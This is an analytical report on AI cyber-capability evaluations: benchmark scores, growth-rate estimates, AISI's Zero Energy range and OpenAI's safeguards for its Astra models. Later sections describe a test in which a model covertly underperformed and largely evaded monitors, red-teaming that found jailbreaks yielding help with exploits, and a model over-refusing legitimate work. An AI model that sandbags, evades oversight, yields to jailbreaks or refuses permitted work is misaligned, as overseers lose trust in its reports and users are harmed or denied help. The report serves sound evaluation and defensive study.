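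Recalling the second flaw is useful in practice because many organizations run old software with flaws that have been public for years. The result is therefore evidence that Astra can attack unpatched systems. It is poor evidence of how well Astra would exploit a newly disclosed flaw, which readers want to know when they use the score to judge how quickly they must install updates. ExploitGym would have rejected the exploit because its judge checks that the model used the intended flaw.

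A model may also perform differently if it recognizes that it is taking a test.

OpenAI's second set reduces the risk that Astra saw the flaws in training, because they date from June to August 2026 and are newer than its training data. This works only if the model can't look the flaws up during the run. It also won't work indefinitely, because the training data of a model trained in late 2026 may include reports of all 20 flaws. To continue the series, OpenAI will have to build another set and run the older models on it.

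The difference between Astra's 100% on the original ExploitBench and its 39.0% on the newer set does not isolate the contribution of memory, because the tests differ in other ways. The original gives partial credit and pools five attempts, while the newer one measures how often the model runs code of its choice. The newer set also includes official releases of Chrome, and OpenAI notes that some flaws in the set may not permit code execution, so a perfect score may be impossible. Sol's score fell even more steeply, from 78.5% to 11.5% under the looser limits. To isolate memory, a tester would need old and new flaws of similar difficulty and the same grader for both.

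Spence and colleagues tried something closer to this with three compression programs. The first was a small program they wrote themselves, the second a well-known public program with about 200 altered lines, and the third a large program of their own. Each came in eight builds. Sol and the older GPT-5.5 solved every build of the first two for less than $3 each. On the third, Sol solved seven builds at about $31 each and GPT-5.5 solved three at about $24 each. Familiar code thus made a full-sized program about as easy as a tiny one. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of memory, because the large program also combines several unusual compression methods and may simply be harder to understand. Even so, testing only the public program would have hidden a large difference between the two models.

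An unpublished test is the best way to keep models from relying on memorized answers, but it leaves outsiders with less to check. Researchers can inspect the original ExploitBench's tasks, repeat a run and look for errors in the grader. For OpenAI's newer set, they have to trust that the software flaws are representative and that the grader works. They also can't tell whether a competitor's model scored low because it was less capable or because the setup didn't suit it.

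As a compromise, the SRE-Bench researchers keep the binaries private but run the benchmark on request for people who want to test a model. Outsiders can therefore get a new score under the same conditions, but they can't inspect the tasks. Five of the paper's 12 authors list OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind among their affiliations, so the benchmark is not wholly independent of the companies whose models it ranks. Any company that runs a private test on its own systems also has to keep the tasks out of its later training data, and outsiders can't verify that it has done so.

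### What reporting standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities. The researchers developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and supply a three-page template for developers. STREAM began with chemical and biological tests, but the researchers considered extending it to cybersecurity relatively straightforward, and most of its questions need no change.

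Under the checklist, the developer should first state which threat a test is relevant to, which results would confirm or exclude a dangerous ability, and what a typical task and answer look like. The developer should then give the number of tasks, the scoring method and where the grading criteria came from. If an AI system grades the answers, the developer should describe it and state whether anyone compared it with human graders or other automatic ones.

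STREAM asks for the exact version of the model, the safeguards in place and the methods used to bring out its best performance. The results should include the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and scores under alternative conditions. The developer should also compare the model with people, or explain why it hasn't and offer another comparison. The last group of questions, on interpretation, covers what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong, what scores the developer expects soon, how long its staff had to study the results before release, and whether they disagreed about them.

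By these criteria, OpenAI documents most of Astra's cyber benchmarks well, giving the number of tasks and explaining what counts as success. It does less well on human comparisons. For a virology test, it reports that 36 experts averaged 22.1%, so readers can compare Astra's 55.8% with expert performance. For the cyber tests, it compares Astra only with Sol, so readers learn that Astra has improved on Sol but not whether it scores above or below a security specialist.

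Other proposals overlap with STREAM. McCaslin and colleagues describe "audit cards", which record the circumstances of an evaluation, such as what computing resources and data the evaluators could use and whether an independent party reviewed the work. They also mention a checklist for capability tests, under which evaluators would register their analysis in advance and disclose prompts and computing budgets. Audit cards would be particularly useful for outside tests like Irregular's, where limited time with a model can lower the score.

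STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test. McCaslin and colleagues state that it doesn't assess the quality of the test itself, so a developer could answer every question on the checklist about a saturated benchmark. The checklist also applies to one report at a time. Developers can use an earlier model as a comparison, but no question covers whether the tasks, the metric or the grader have changed since the previous report. Developers would need to add that information for a fast-moving series of cyber scores.

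### The fields a cyber result needs

The table lists ten fields that would let a reader decide whether two cyber scores are comparable. The right-hand column fills them in for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, using its internal SRE-Bench result at Max effort from Spence and colleagues.

| Field | Opus 5.5 on SRE-Bench |
|---|---|
| Test and version | 262 private binaries from 19 programs |
| Grader and rule for success | Automatic grader with fixed rules; all six tasks required |
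| Score and number of attempts | 82.1% in one attempt, 98.1% in four |
| Runs without a result | Not given separately; the score covers 1,048 attempts |
| Tools and prompt | Claude Code; prompt with one added sentence on malware clean-up |
| Budget | No cap; average of 321,100 output tokens per attempt |
| Model version | Opus 5.5, with no exact checkpoint |
| Safeguards | Cyber safeguards off |
| Possible exposure in training | Low; the researchers wrote the programs and have not released them |
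| Another model under the same conditions | Mythos 5.1, with 53.9% and 61.8%; no earlier Opus model |

These details are enough for a fair comparison with Mythos 5.1, which used the same tools and prompt. A comparison with Astra is less reliable because Astra worked through Codex. Opus 5 scored 12.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.1%, but this more than sixfold increase can't show how far Opus has progressed, because the Opus 5 score comes from the public setting, with safeguards and limits.

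Sol's results give a rough idea of how much of that increase the setting could explain. Sol's odds of solving a binary were 2.7 times as high in the internal setting at Max as in the public one. If the same ratio held for Opus 5, it would have scored about 28% internally, and 82.1% would be roughly three times that. Sol may be a poor guide to another company's model, so Anthropic would have to run Opus 5 without the limits and safeguards to measure the setting's effect.

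## How do outsiders estimate the trend?

Outsiders can estimate how fast AI cyber capability is growing by copying scores from system cards or running their own tests. Copying takes little effort, but it produces short series of scores because developers retire saturated tests, as OpenAI did with its CTF set.

An organization that runs its own tests can give old and new models the same tasks, tools and budget, which avoids most of the problems with comparing scores from two cards. But it has to pay for staff and computing, and it needs access to the models, sometimes before release. AISI and other testers have published growth rates for cyber capability based on such tests.

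### From task times to a doubling time

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains how the institute calculates a growth rate from test results. AISI starts with a set of self-contained exercises in which a model must find and exploit a weakness, for example by reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. It assigns each exercise the time a human expert would need. It timed people on more than a third of the exercises and uses experts' estimates for the rest.

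AISI then runs each model on the exercises, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and records how often it succeeds. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer. AISI uses the success rates to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds with a chosen probability, mainly 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes, so it would succeed in 80% of attempts at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

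METR uses the same approach for software tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures. Such a curve can be written as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon at 50% and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h/4^(1/b). If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. Two testers can therefore publish very different horizons for one model and both be right.

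The last step is to plot the horizons of the most capable models against their dates and fit an exponential curve:

H = H₀ × 2^(m/d)

H₀ is the starting horizon, m is the number of months since the start, and d is the doubling time in months. If a 16-minute horizon doubles every eight months, it reaches 45 minutes after one year and about two hours after two years. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it reaches 94 minutes after one year and more than nine hours after two years. AISI calls the curve an imperfect model and does not offer it as a prediction.

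### From eight months to 4.7

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. DSIT, the government department that AISI belongs to, made this public in December in a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In February 2026, AISI internally estimated a new doubling time of 4.7 months for the 80% horizon. This estimate covers the period since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

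The February figure doesn't depend heavily on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both the eight-month and the 4.7-month trends. AISI wrote in May that it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

One reason for this uncertainty is that the models could solve almost every task in the test. Only six of AISI's exercises take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and it also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. If those six are a random sample of long tasks, the Wilson interval for a perfect score runs from about 61% to 100%. Even a model that never failed might therefore have a true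 success rate below 80% on tasks of that length, or it might have a horizon of several days.

Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon, so the limit keeps the test usable for a little longer. AISI also uses a simple scaffold (the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of its work). Both choices make scores comparable over time but lower than a well-funded attacker could get, so the doubling time measures progress at a small, fixed budget.

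The 4.7-month estimate thus covers models up to February 2026, and it was probably already too slow by May. AISI later described the pace in words that can't be converted into a number of months. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI wrote on December 1 that progress since April had been "striking" and that there was no evidence that the acceleration would slow down.

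### Do other estimates agree?

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that applied METR's method to offensive cyber tasks with help from ten professional security experts. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months when measured from 2019 and 5.7 months when measured from 2024, so the estimate depends heavily on the starting date.

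AISI also checked its estimate against METR's software results. It fitted its own curve to METR's published horizons and got a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included.

| Estimate | Where the data came from | Reliability | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | AISI's own cyber tests | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
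| AISI, February 2026 | AISI's own cyber tests | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | Lyptus's own cyber tests | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | Lyptus's own cyber tests | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| AISI's fit to METR's data, since late 2024 | METR's own software tests | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

The three estimates that start in 2024 range from 4.2 to 5.7 months. They agree fairly closely given their different tasks, experts and token limits, but the difference compounds. After two years, the slowest rate gives 19-fold growth and the fastest gives 52-fold.

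Models seem to have quickly outpaced the Lyptus trend. Lyptus found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of roughly three hours with two million tokens. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, the horizon would have been just under four hours in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI found that Mythos Preview, with a similar token limit, solved every task of eight hours or more. AISI's long tasks may be easier for a model than Lyptus's, so this isn't a strict test of the forecast. But AISI's trend also underestimated performance on AISI's own tasks.

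Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, ranked 18 models by what they did in a live network. It scored them from network traffic and machine logs, and disregarded the models' own accounts of their success. The tests include finding flaws in compiled programs without the source code. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Mythos scored 80, Grok 4.5 scored 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46. Mythos was the only model to take over the network's central accounts without being given a stolen password.

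A ranking at one date can't show a growth rate, but Booz Allen's follow-up test shows a source of growth that an estimate can miss. Claude Sonnet 5 had come 15th with a score of 13. Booz Allen then paired it with a cheap piece of attack software, which was enough to change the ranking. Attackers can improve this software without waiting for a new model. AISI's doubling time leaves out such improvements because AISI holds its scaffold constant to isolate progress in the models.

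### The Last Ones

AISI built its first two cyber ranges to test whether models could sustain an attack over many steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the first, The Last Ones, as a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the second, Cooling Tower, as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the model starts with access to a small network that nobody is defending. AISI counts the steps each model completes, so it can compare models even if none finishes.

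AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and each generation did better than the one before. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens also improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign that the gains were levelling off. An operator could get these gains by spending more money, without any particular skill.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower.

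Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview. If both had the same underlying success rate, results at least as far apart as 3 and 6 successes would occur about 37% of the time. No model had succeeded before April, and models from two developers succeeded in May. That change is much harder to attribute to chance.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concludes from its own tests that CTF tasks may be close to saturation, and cites AISI's work on Mythos Preview as a sign that ranges full of passive, vulnerable systems may soon be saturated too. RAND recommends adding active defenders. It also saw one model continue from another model's progress against a target, which saved time and money. AISI's ranges start each model from the beginning, so they don't measure this advantage.

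### Zero Energy

AISI responded to the early successes by building harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports results on Zero Energy, the hardest range so far. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. Zero Energy has no planted way in and has stronger security controls than The Last Ones.

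The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separately administered groups of Windows machines, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software on the machines scans for attacks.

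The model starts on a separate computer that is connected to the network, but it has no login details. To succeed, it must recover the hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the main administrator account in the research group. An attacker with that hash can take control of the research machines. AISI gave the models this objective but no hints or internet access.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
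|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

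The success counts don't show a clear difference between the two Astra models, but the one OpenAI released eleven weeks later was cheaper and faster, with a 64% lower median time.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. No security team watched the network or responded to alarms, so the results can't show whether the models would have escaped notice. AISI also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it worked badly inside the simulation. Turning it off may have helped the models steal passwords.

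The setup error that gave the models extra internal access was in the range's router. AISI intended the models to break into outward-facing machines before reaching the protected systems behind them. The error let the models skip that stage by making their connections appear to come from inside the network. Sol presumably had the same shortcut and still failed every time, so the error alone doesn't explain the Astra models' success.

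Other features of the test may have made it harder or held the models back. Real companies often have old, neglected systems, which Zero Energy lacks. AISI thinks that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling". That description is reasonable for the skill of moving through an undefended network, but not for a whole intrusion, since the models never had to get in from outside or hide from defenders.

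GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs give a 95% interval of 76% to 100% for its success rate, but all the runs were on one network, Zero Energy. The interval therefore describes how reliably the model would solve Zero Energy again and can't be used to estimate the share of other companies' networks it could take over.

### Could a reader of the September card have foreseen it?

The Astra card, published almost three months earlier, contained evidence on both sides. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, but Irregular had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and a reader could reasonably have counted a hardened company network as one.

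Astra had done much better than Sol in Irregular's long attack scenarios, so a reader could have predicted that it would also do much better on Zero Energy and might sometimes succeed. Its perfect record of 11 successes in 11 runs was much harder to predict. Astra's average success rate in Irregular's scenarios was 59%. If it had the same 59% chance in every run on Zero Energy, the probability of a perfect record would have been only 0.3%. If it instead solved 59% of scenarios every time and never solved the others, the probability of a perfect record on a new scenario would have been 59%. The averages aren't enough to work out where between these extremes the true probability lay, and a network without a planted route was probably harder than a typical scenario.

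Sol's high score on separate steps was an even worse guide to whether it could find and complete a whole route. It had succeeded in 94% of Irregular's short network-attack exercises but never solved Zero Energy.

AISI had far more information than a reader of the card, because it had designed the range, knew its defences and had tested several generations of models on similar problems. It still expected the range to outlast the models of 2026. Engadget quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that the institute expected it to hold "for a lot longer". Since AISI was wrong about its own test, more detail in the Astra card would probably not have been enough for an outsider to predict the result.

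CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress in 2026 was also faster than AISI's other forecasts, even though the institute kept raising them during the year. The Zero Energy forecast is a slightly unfair example because it was about the network as designed, and the models attacked a version with a security hole. AISI's original forecast will look better if the Astra models fail its planned test from outside the network.

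In 2025, the NCSC made a longer-range forecast of how AI would affect the cyber threat up to 2027. According to ISMS.online's summary, one of its conclusions was that a "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber-attack" was unlikely before 2027. Zero Energy doesn't refute this, because it was a simulation that skipped the first stage of an attack and had no defenders. But an organization that took the forecast as a reason to wait until 2027 would have had little time left to prepare.

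Another part of the assessment has held up better. NCSC noted that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and judged that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Published exploit-writing scores have since improved, as this forecast implied, although they don't measure how soon criminals attack.

AISI thinks the models' behaviour on Zero Energy supports OpenAI's decision to place both at Critical. The result relates mostly to OpenAI's condition about carrying out original attacks from start to finish, whereas OpenAI's own explanation emphasized zero-days. The result is useful evidence because AISI chose the target and ran the test, but because of the shortcut in the router, the models did not complete the attack from the very start.

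### What governments and defenders did

British ministers used AISI's evidence before Zero Energy existed. In an open letter to business leaders in April 2026, the UK government called the trajectory "clear", presented AISI's work as an independently verified assessment of what models could do, and told companies to plan for rapid increases in AI capability over the next year. That was a sensible use of a trend estimate, because a company can decide to prepare without knowing whether the doubling time is four months or six.

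AISI shared the Zero Energy findings with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, before publishing them, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The day before publication, he called for clear limits to keep AI under human control. In response to the results, OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber help. Those safeguards affect what a public user can do with the model, but not AISI's measurement of its ability.

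The NCSC published advice on the same day as the results. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organizations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also warned that the test does not prove AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today", or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

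Haigh nevertheless thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks by themselves. Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének* (2026) reports that this is because the NCSC considers Zero Energy better protected than many real networks. His estimate depends on AISI's data and also on the NCSC's knowledge of how badly some companies protect themselves. AISI has not tested the models on a sample of real companies, so nobody can say what share of companies is vulnerable.

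The NCSC's advice was to:

- disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet, and put the others behind a login system or private network;
- fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days;
- monitor continuously for intruders, and plan how to isolate and recover systems;
- replace or take offline old systems that staff can't scan, update or monitor;
- protect administrator accounts, use passkeys where possible, keep tested backups and rehearse the response to an attack.

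Haigh acknowledged that only the urgency was new. Monitoring deserves particular attention because it is the main defence that Zero Energy left out. The Astra models got past the range's automated security software every time, but AISI has no evidence yet on how they would fare against people who can investigate an alarm and cut off a machine. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an alert team some time to act.

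O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the UK's NCSC had seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers combined software made for authorized security testing with inexpensive open-weight models, or bought access to other models from illegal resellers. They exploited no new vulnerabilities, but they could attack faster and more persistently at low cost. Growth in this kind of attack depends more on which models anyone can download than on the best model's score.

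### How far behind are open-weight models?

Public versions of Astra have safeguards, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and run it unobserved. Results from testing today's restricted models without safeguards therefore roughly show what capabilities attackers will have when open-weight models catch up. Defenders have until then to prepare.

AISI estimated this lag by testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open-weight models, on its short cyber exercises and its ranges. Haigh puts the current lag at four to six months, based on AISI's reporting. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

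The lag can shrink without open-weight models getting closer in ability, because the best models are also improving faster. With a doubling time of eight months, a lag of six to ten months corresponds to a 1.7- to 2.4-fold difference in time horizon. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to six months corresponds to a 1.8- to 2.4-fold difference. On these rough figures, the gap in ability hardly changed. Defenders still had less time to prepare for a given ability, which is what matters for their planning.

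The size of the lag also depends on which model counts as the frontier. In Booz Allen's ranking, the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 scored 38 and 37, just above Claude Opus 4.8 at 36 but less than half of Mythos's 80. A lag averaged over many tasks could hide the abilities where the best restricted model leads by the most.

Haigh expects open-weight models with cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Adding four to six months to Astra's release date gives January to March 2027, and doing the same for GPT-6.2 Astra gives mid-March to mid-May. He allows for the whole year, which is wise given how uncertain the lag is. Outsiders will be able to check this forecast without a developer's help, since AISI can run any open-weight model on Zero Energy as soon as it is released.

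## What do cards reveal about safeguards?

Without production safeguards, Astra exploited 42.4% of the flaws in ExploitGym. This score doesn't measure how much of that ability someone with an ordinary account can use, which depends on whether Astra refuses the request, a monitor blocks the answer, OpenAI restricts the account, or the user has special permission. In a separate test under standard access, Astra completed only 2.4% of exploit-writing tasks.

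If someone stole Astra's weights, its score with safeguards off would be the better guide to the risk, because the monitors and account checks run on OpenAI's systems and would not cover the stolen copy. When people use Astra through OpenAI, the risk depends on the safeguards as well as the model's ability.

### The layers around Astra

OpenAI designed Astra's cyber safeguards to prevent malicious users from getting Astra to write new exploits or run an attack, and to prevent Astra from breaking into a system without anyone's permission. The table lists the main layers. "Dual-use" work can serve both defence and attack.

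| Layer | What it does | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Astra declines disallowed requests. A stricter setting, for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, also refuses most dual-use work. | Safety scores and resistance to jailbreaks |
| Misuse monitor | A fast classifier scans conversations for cyber topics. A second model examines the flagged ones and can block the answer. | Results on a set of difficult examples |
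| Misalignment monitor | It checks Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorized behaviour, and can pause or end a conversation. | Tests of whether Astra can evade monitors |
| Account enforcement | OpenAI reviews accounts that show signs of misuse. | Possible responses, from extra monitoring to a ban |
| Trusted access | Vetted users get fewer restrictions on defensive work. | Task completion with and without the extra access |

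Layers add the most protection when they fail on different requests. Suppose Astra fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests and the misuse monitor misses 10%. If the failures are unrelated, 1% of harmful requests get past both. If the monitor misses exactly the requests that Astra accepts, 10% still get through. For its biology safeguards, OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers to make their failures less alike. Readers still can't multiply the published scores for two layers to get a combined failure rate, because they don't know how much the failures overlap.

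OpenAI acknowledges that a user could combine individually permissible steps, across several sessions, accounts and products, into something harmful. Account enforcement addresses this problem, which checks on single answers can't solve. Repeated attempts to build chains of exploits can therefore trigger a review even if no single request would justify a ban.

The safeguards in a card may not apply to every model it covers. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card but gave them the safeguards described in the GPT-5.6 card, because it rates both models High rather than Critical. Readers therefore need the GPT-5.6 card to learn how OpenAI protects the two models.

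### What the completion rates count

Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, has two tiers. In August, Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, and Daybreak Red gave them GPT-5.6 Cyber for more advanced research, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Sol kept its trained refusals, so it could still refuse some highly dual-use requests from Blue users, as eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* mentions.

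The Astra card shows how much difference Blue makes to work on proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that an attacker could use a flaw, and to red-teaming, which is an authorized simulated attack.

| Task | Sol, standard | Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Each percentage is the share of tasks the model completed. A task can remain incomplete because the model refused, a filter blocked the answer, or the model tried and failed. Restrictions explain most of the incomplete exploit creation tasks under standard access, since Astra completed 92% with Blue. Astra also completed fewer of these tasks than Sol under standard access, although it is better at writing exploits. The tasks are probably easier than those in ExploitGym, where Astra failed more than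 half the time without production safeguards.

OpenAI ran this test to check that its safeguards don't prevent useful defensive work, not to measure how well they resist a determined attacker. The 2.4% therefore doesn't mean the safeguards have a 97.6% chance of stopping an attack. An attacker may need only one exploit, can choose among many flaws, and can try again. If every try had an independent 2.4% chance of success, 29 tries would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. In practice, a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again, but an attacker can also change the request. An incomplete answer may also contain enough to help a skilled person complete the exploit.

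The figure can also overstate the danger, since a working exploit is only part of an attack. Estimating risk from a completion rate would require knowing how many people try, what else they can do, and what they could achieve with another model.

OpenAI also reports that Astra, even with Daybreak Blue, fully completed only 3.5% of requests in its Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate test. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that these requests involve developing chains of exploits, bypassing authentication, gaining higher privileges and other advanced work. The 3.5% is compatible with the 92% in the table because the requests differ. Blue is intended for tasks such as proving that a reported flaw is real, and much of the work in the advanced test falls outside its purposes.

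On the same advanced requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% under standard access and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%, although it scored about ten points lower than Astra on ExploitGym. Most of the gap between 95.0% and 3.5% must therefore come from what OpenAI allows each model to do. A high completion rate also doesn't mean better work. The Next Web reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber was worse than ordinary Sol at finding vulnerabilities and writing reports, and that OpenAI attributed this to shorter and less detailed write-ups.

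The 3.5% counts only full completions, so readers can't tell how often Astra gave partial help. If it gave useful but incomplete answers to another 20% of the requests, the published figure would be the same.

The low rates under standard access also provide little evidence about approved users, for whom safety depends on vetting, monitoring and account security. OpenAI lists stolen accounts among the risks and gives individual members only standard access until they turn on stronger account protection. An intruder who got into a Blue account anyway would face restrictions closer to those in the 92% column than those in the 2.4% column.

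### Tests of refusals and monitors

Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%) on a fixed set of adversarial prompts, compared with 59.0% for Sol (53.9% to 64.1%). OpenAI ran the test without production monitors, so it measures only trained refusals. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of prompts is a more likely explanation, because OpenAI's attacking models had designed them to defeat earlier models, which made low scores for those models likely. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to create training data.

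A second test lets the attacker adapt over a conversation. OpenAI reports results for different numbers of attempts, and the model passes only if it withholds harmful help every time. This is closer to facing an attacker who needs only one success. Astra also improved on earlier models in this test.

On less adversarial material, the results are mixed. OpenAI rates each response or sequence of actions from 0 (clearly disallowed) to 1 (safe and allowed) and publishes the average. In conversations from real use, Astra scored 0.970 and Sol 0.983. In the more realistic of two kinds of simulated agent task, Astra scored 0.997 and Sol 0.985. An average of 0.970 could mean that 3% of the responses were clearly disallowed and the rest were fully safe, or that a larger share were slightly unsafe, so it does not show that Astra blocked 97% of harmful requests.

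A model can also do well on refusal tests by refusing too much. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the family, refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Without that warning, a reader might conclude that Luna has better safeguards than Sol.

OpenAI tested the misuse monitor on borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigations team, and synthetic examples. It publishes the performance of the two-stage system as a whole and reports that the second-stage model performs comparably to GPT-5.5, which presumably means the monitor used for GPT-5.5. If so, the second stage performed about as well as before, while the model it guards became much better at writing exploits.

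Testing the monitor on selected examples can't establish its false-negative rate on real misuse, the share it misses. Attackers may behave differently from the examples, and nobody knows how many attackers there are. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations involve serious misuse, and that the monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. The ten it missed would be among nearly 990,000 unflagged conversations, so even OpenAI could not count them without reviewing a very large sample.

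False alarms also disrupt legitimate users. The interruptions OpenAI warned of can affect even work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A developer that lowered the monitor's threshold to try to catch every attacker would stop more legitimate work.

OpenAI is more forthcoming about weaknesses in its misalignment monitoring. In one test, it told Astra to underperform on programming tasks and hide this from monitors. The first stage of the production monitor detected only 2.1% of the cases. OpenAI concluded that it would "likely be unable to catch it reliably" if the model tried to underperform covertly. But when OpenAI told Astra to break into a decoy server, a monitor that could see the model's reasoning and actions detected every successful attack. Deliberate failure is presumably harder to detect because it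 can look like an honest mistake, while a break-in leaves evidence in the model's commands.

These results come from a model following instructions to misbehave, so they do not show that Astra hides its ability without being told to. They still matter for the capability scores, because if a model underperformed on purpose, its safeguards-off results could be too low without OpenAI noticing.

AISI raised a more practical concern about outside monitoring. The API often failed to return summaries of Astra's reasoning, omitting them in up to 80% of cases during long simulated cyber tasks. If the same happens in ordinary use, customers who rely on the summaries to supervise the model will often have none to check. AISI did not test whether Astra could evade monitors.

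### Attempts to break the safeguards

Before the release, OpenAI tested Astra and its safeguards together against known jailbreaks, variations on them and new ones. Neither the previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor the variations produced qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. However, the search for new techniques found jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development. OpenAI added mitigations and continues to test them. In its account of the search, OpenAI does not say how many of these jailbreaks it found, how much help they got from Astra or how many still worked after the changes.

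OpenAI estimates that one measured portion of the automated testing took the equivalent of 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. That is about 23 years on one chip, or a little over eight days on 1,000 chips. The total was larger, because the estimate includes only the computing used to run Astra, not the models attacking it.

The number of hours shows that OpenAI made a serious effort, but it is weak evidence of how long an attacker would need. OpenAI doesn't report how many of those hours came before the first successful jailbreak. Its testers could also read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which made weaknesses easier to find. An outsider would lack those advantages, but might have a new idea, or might need a jailbreak that works for only one task rather than many.

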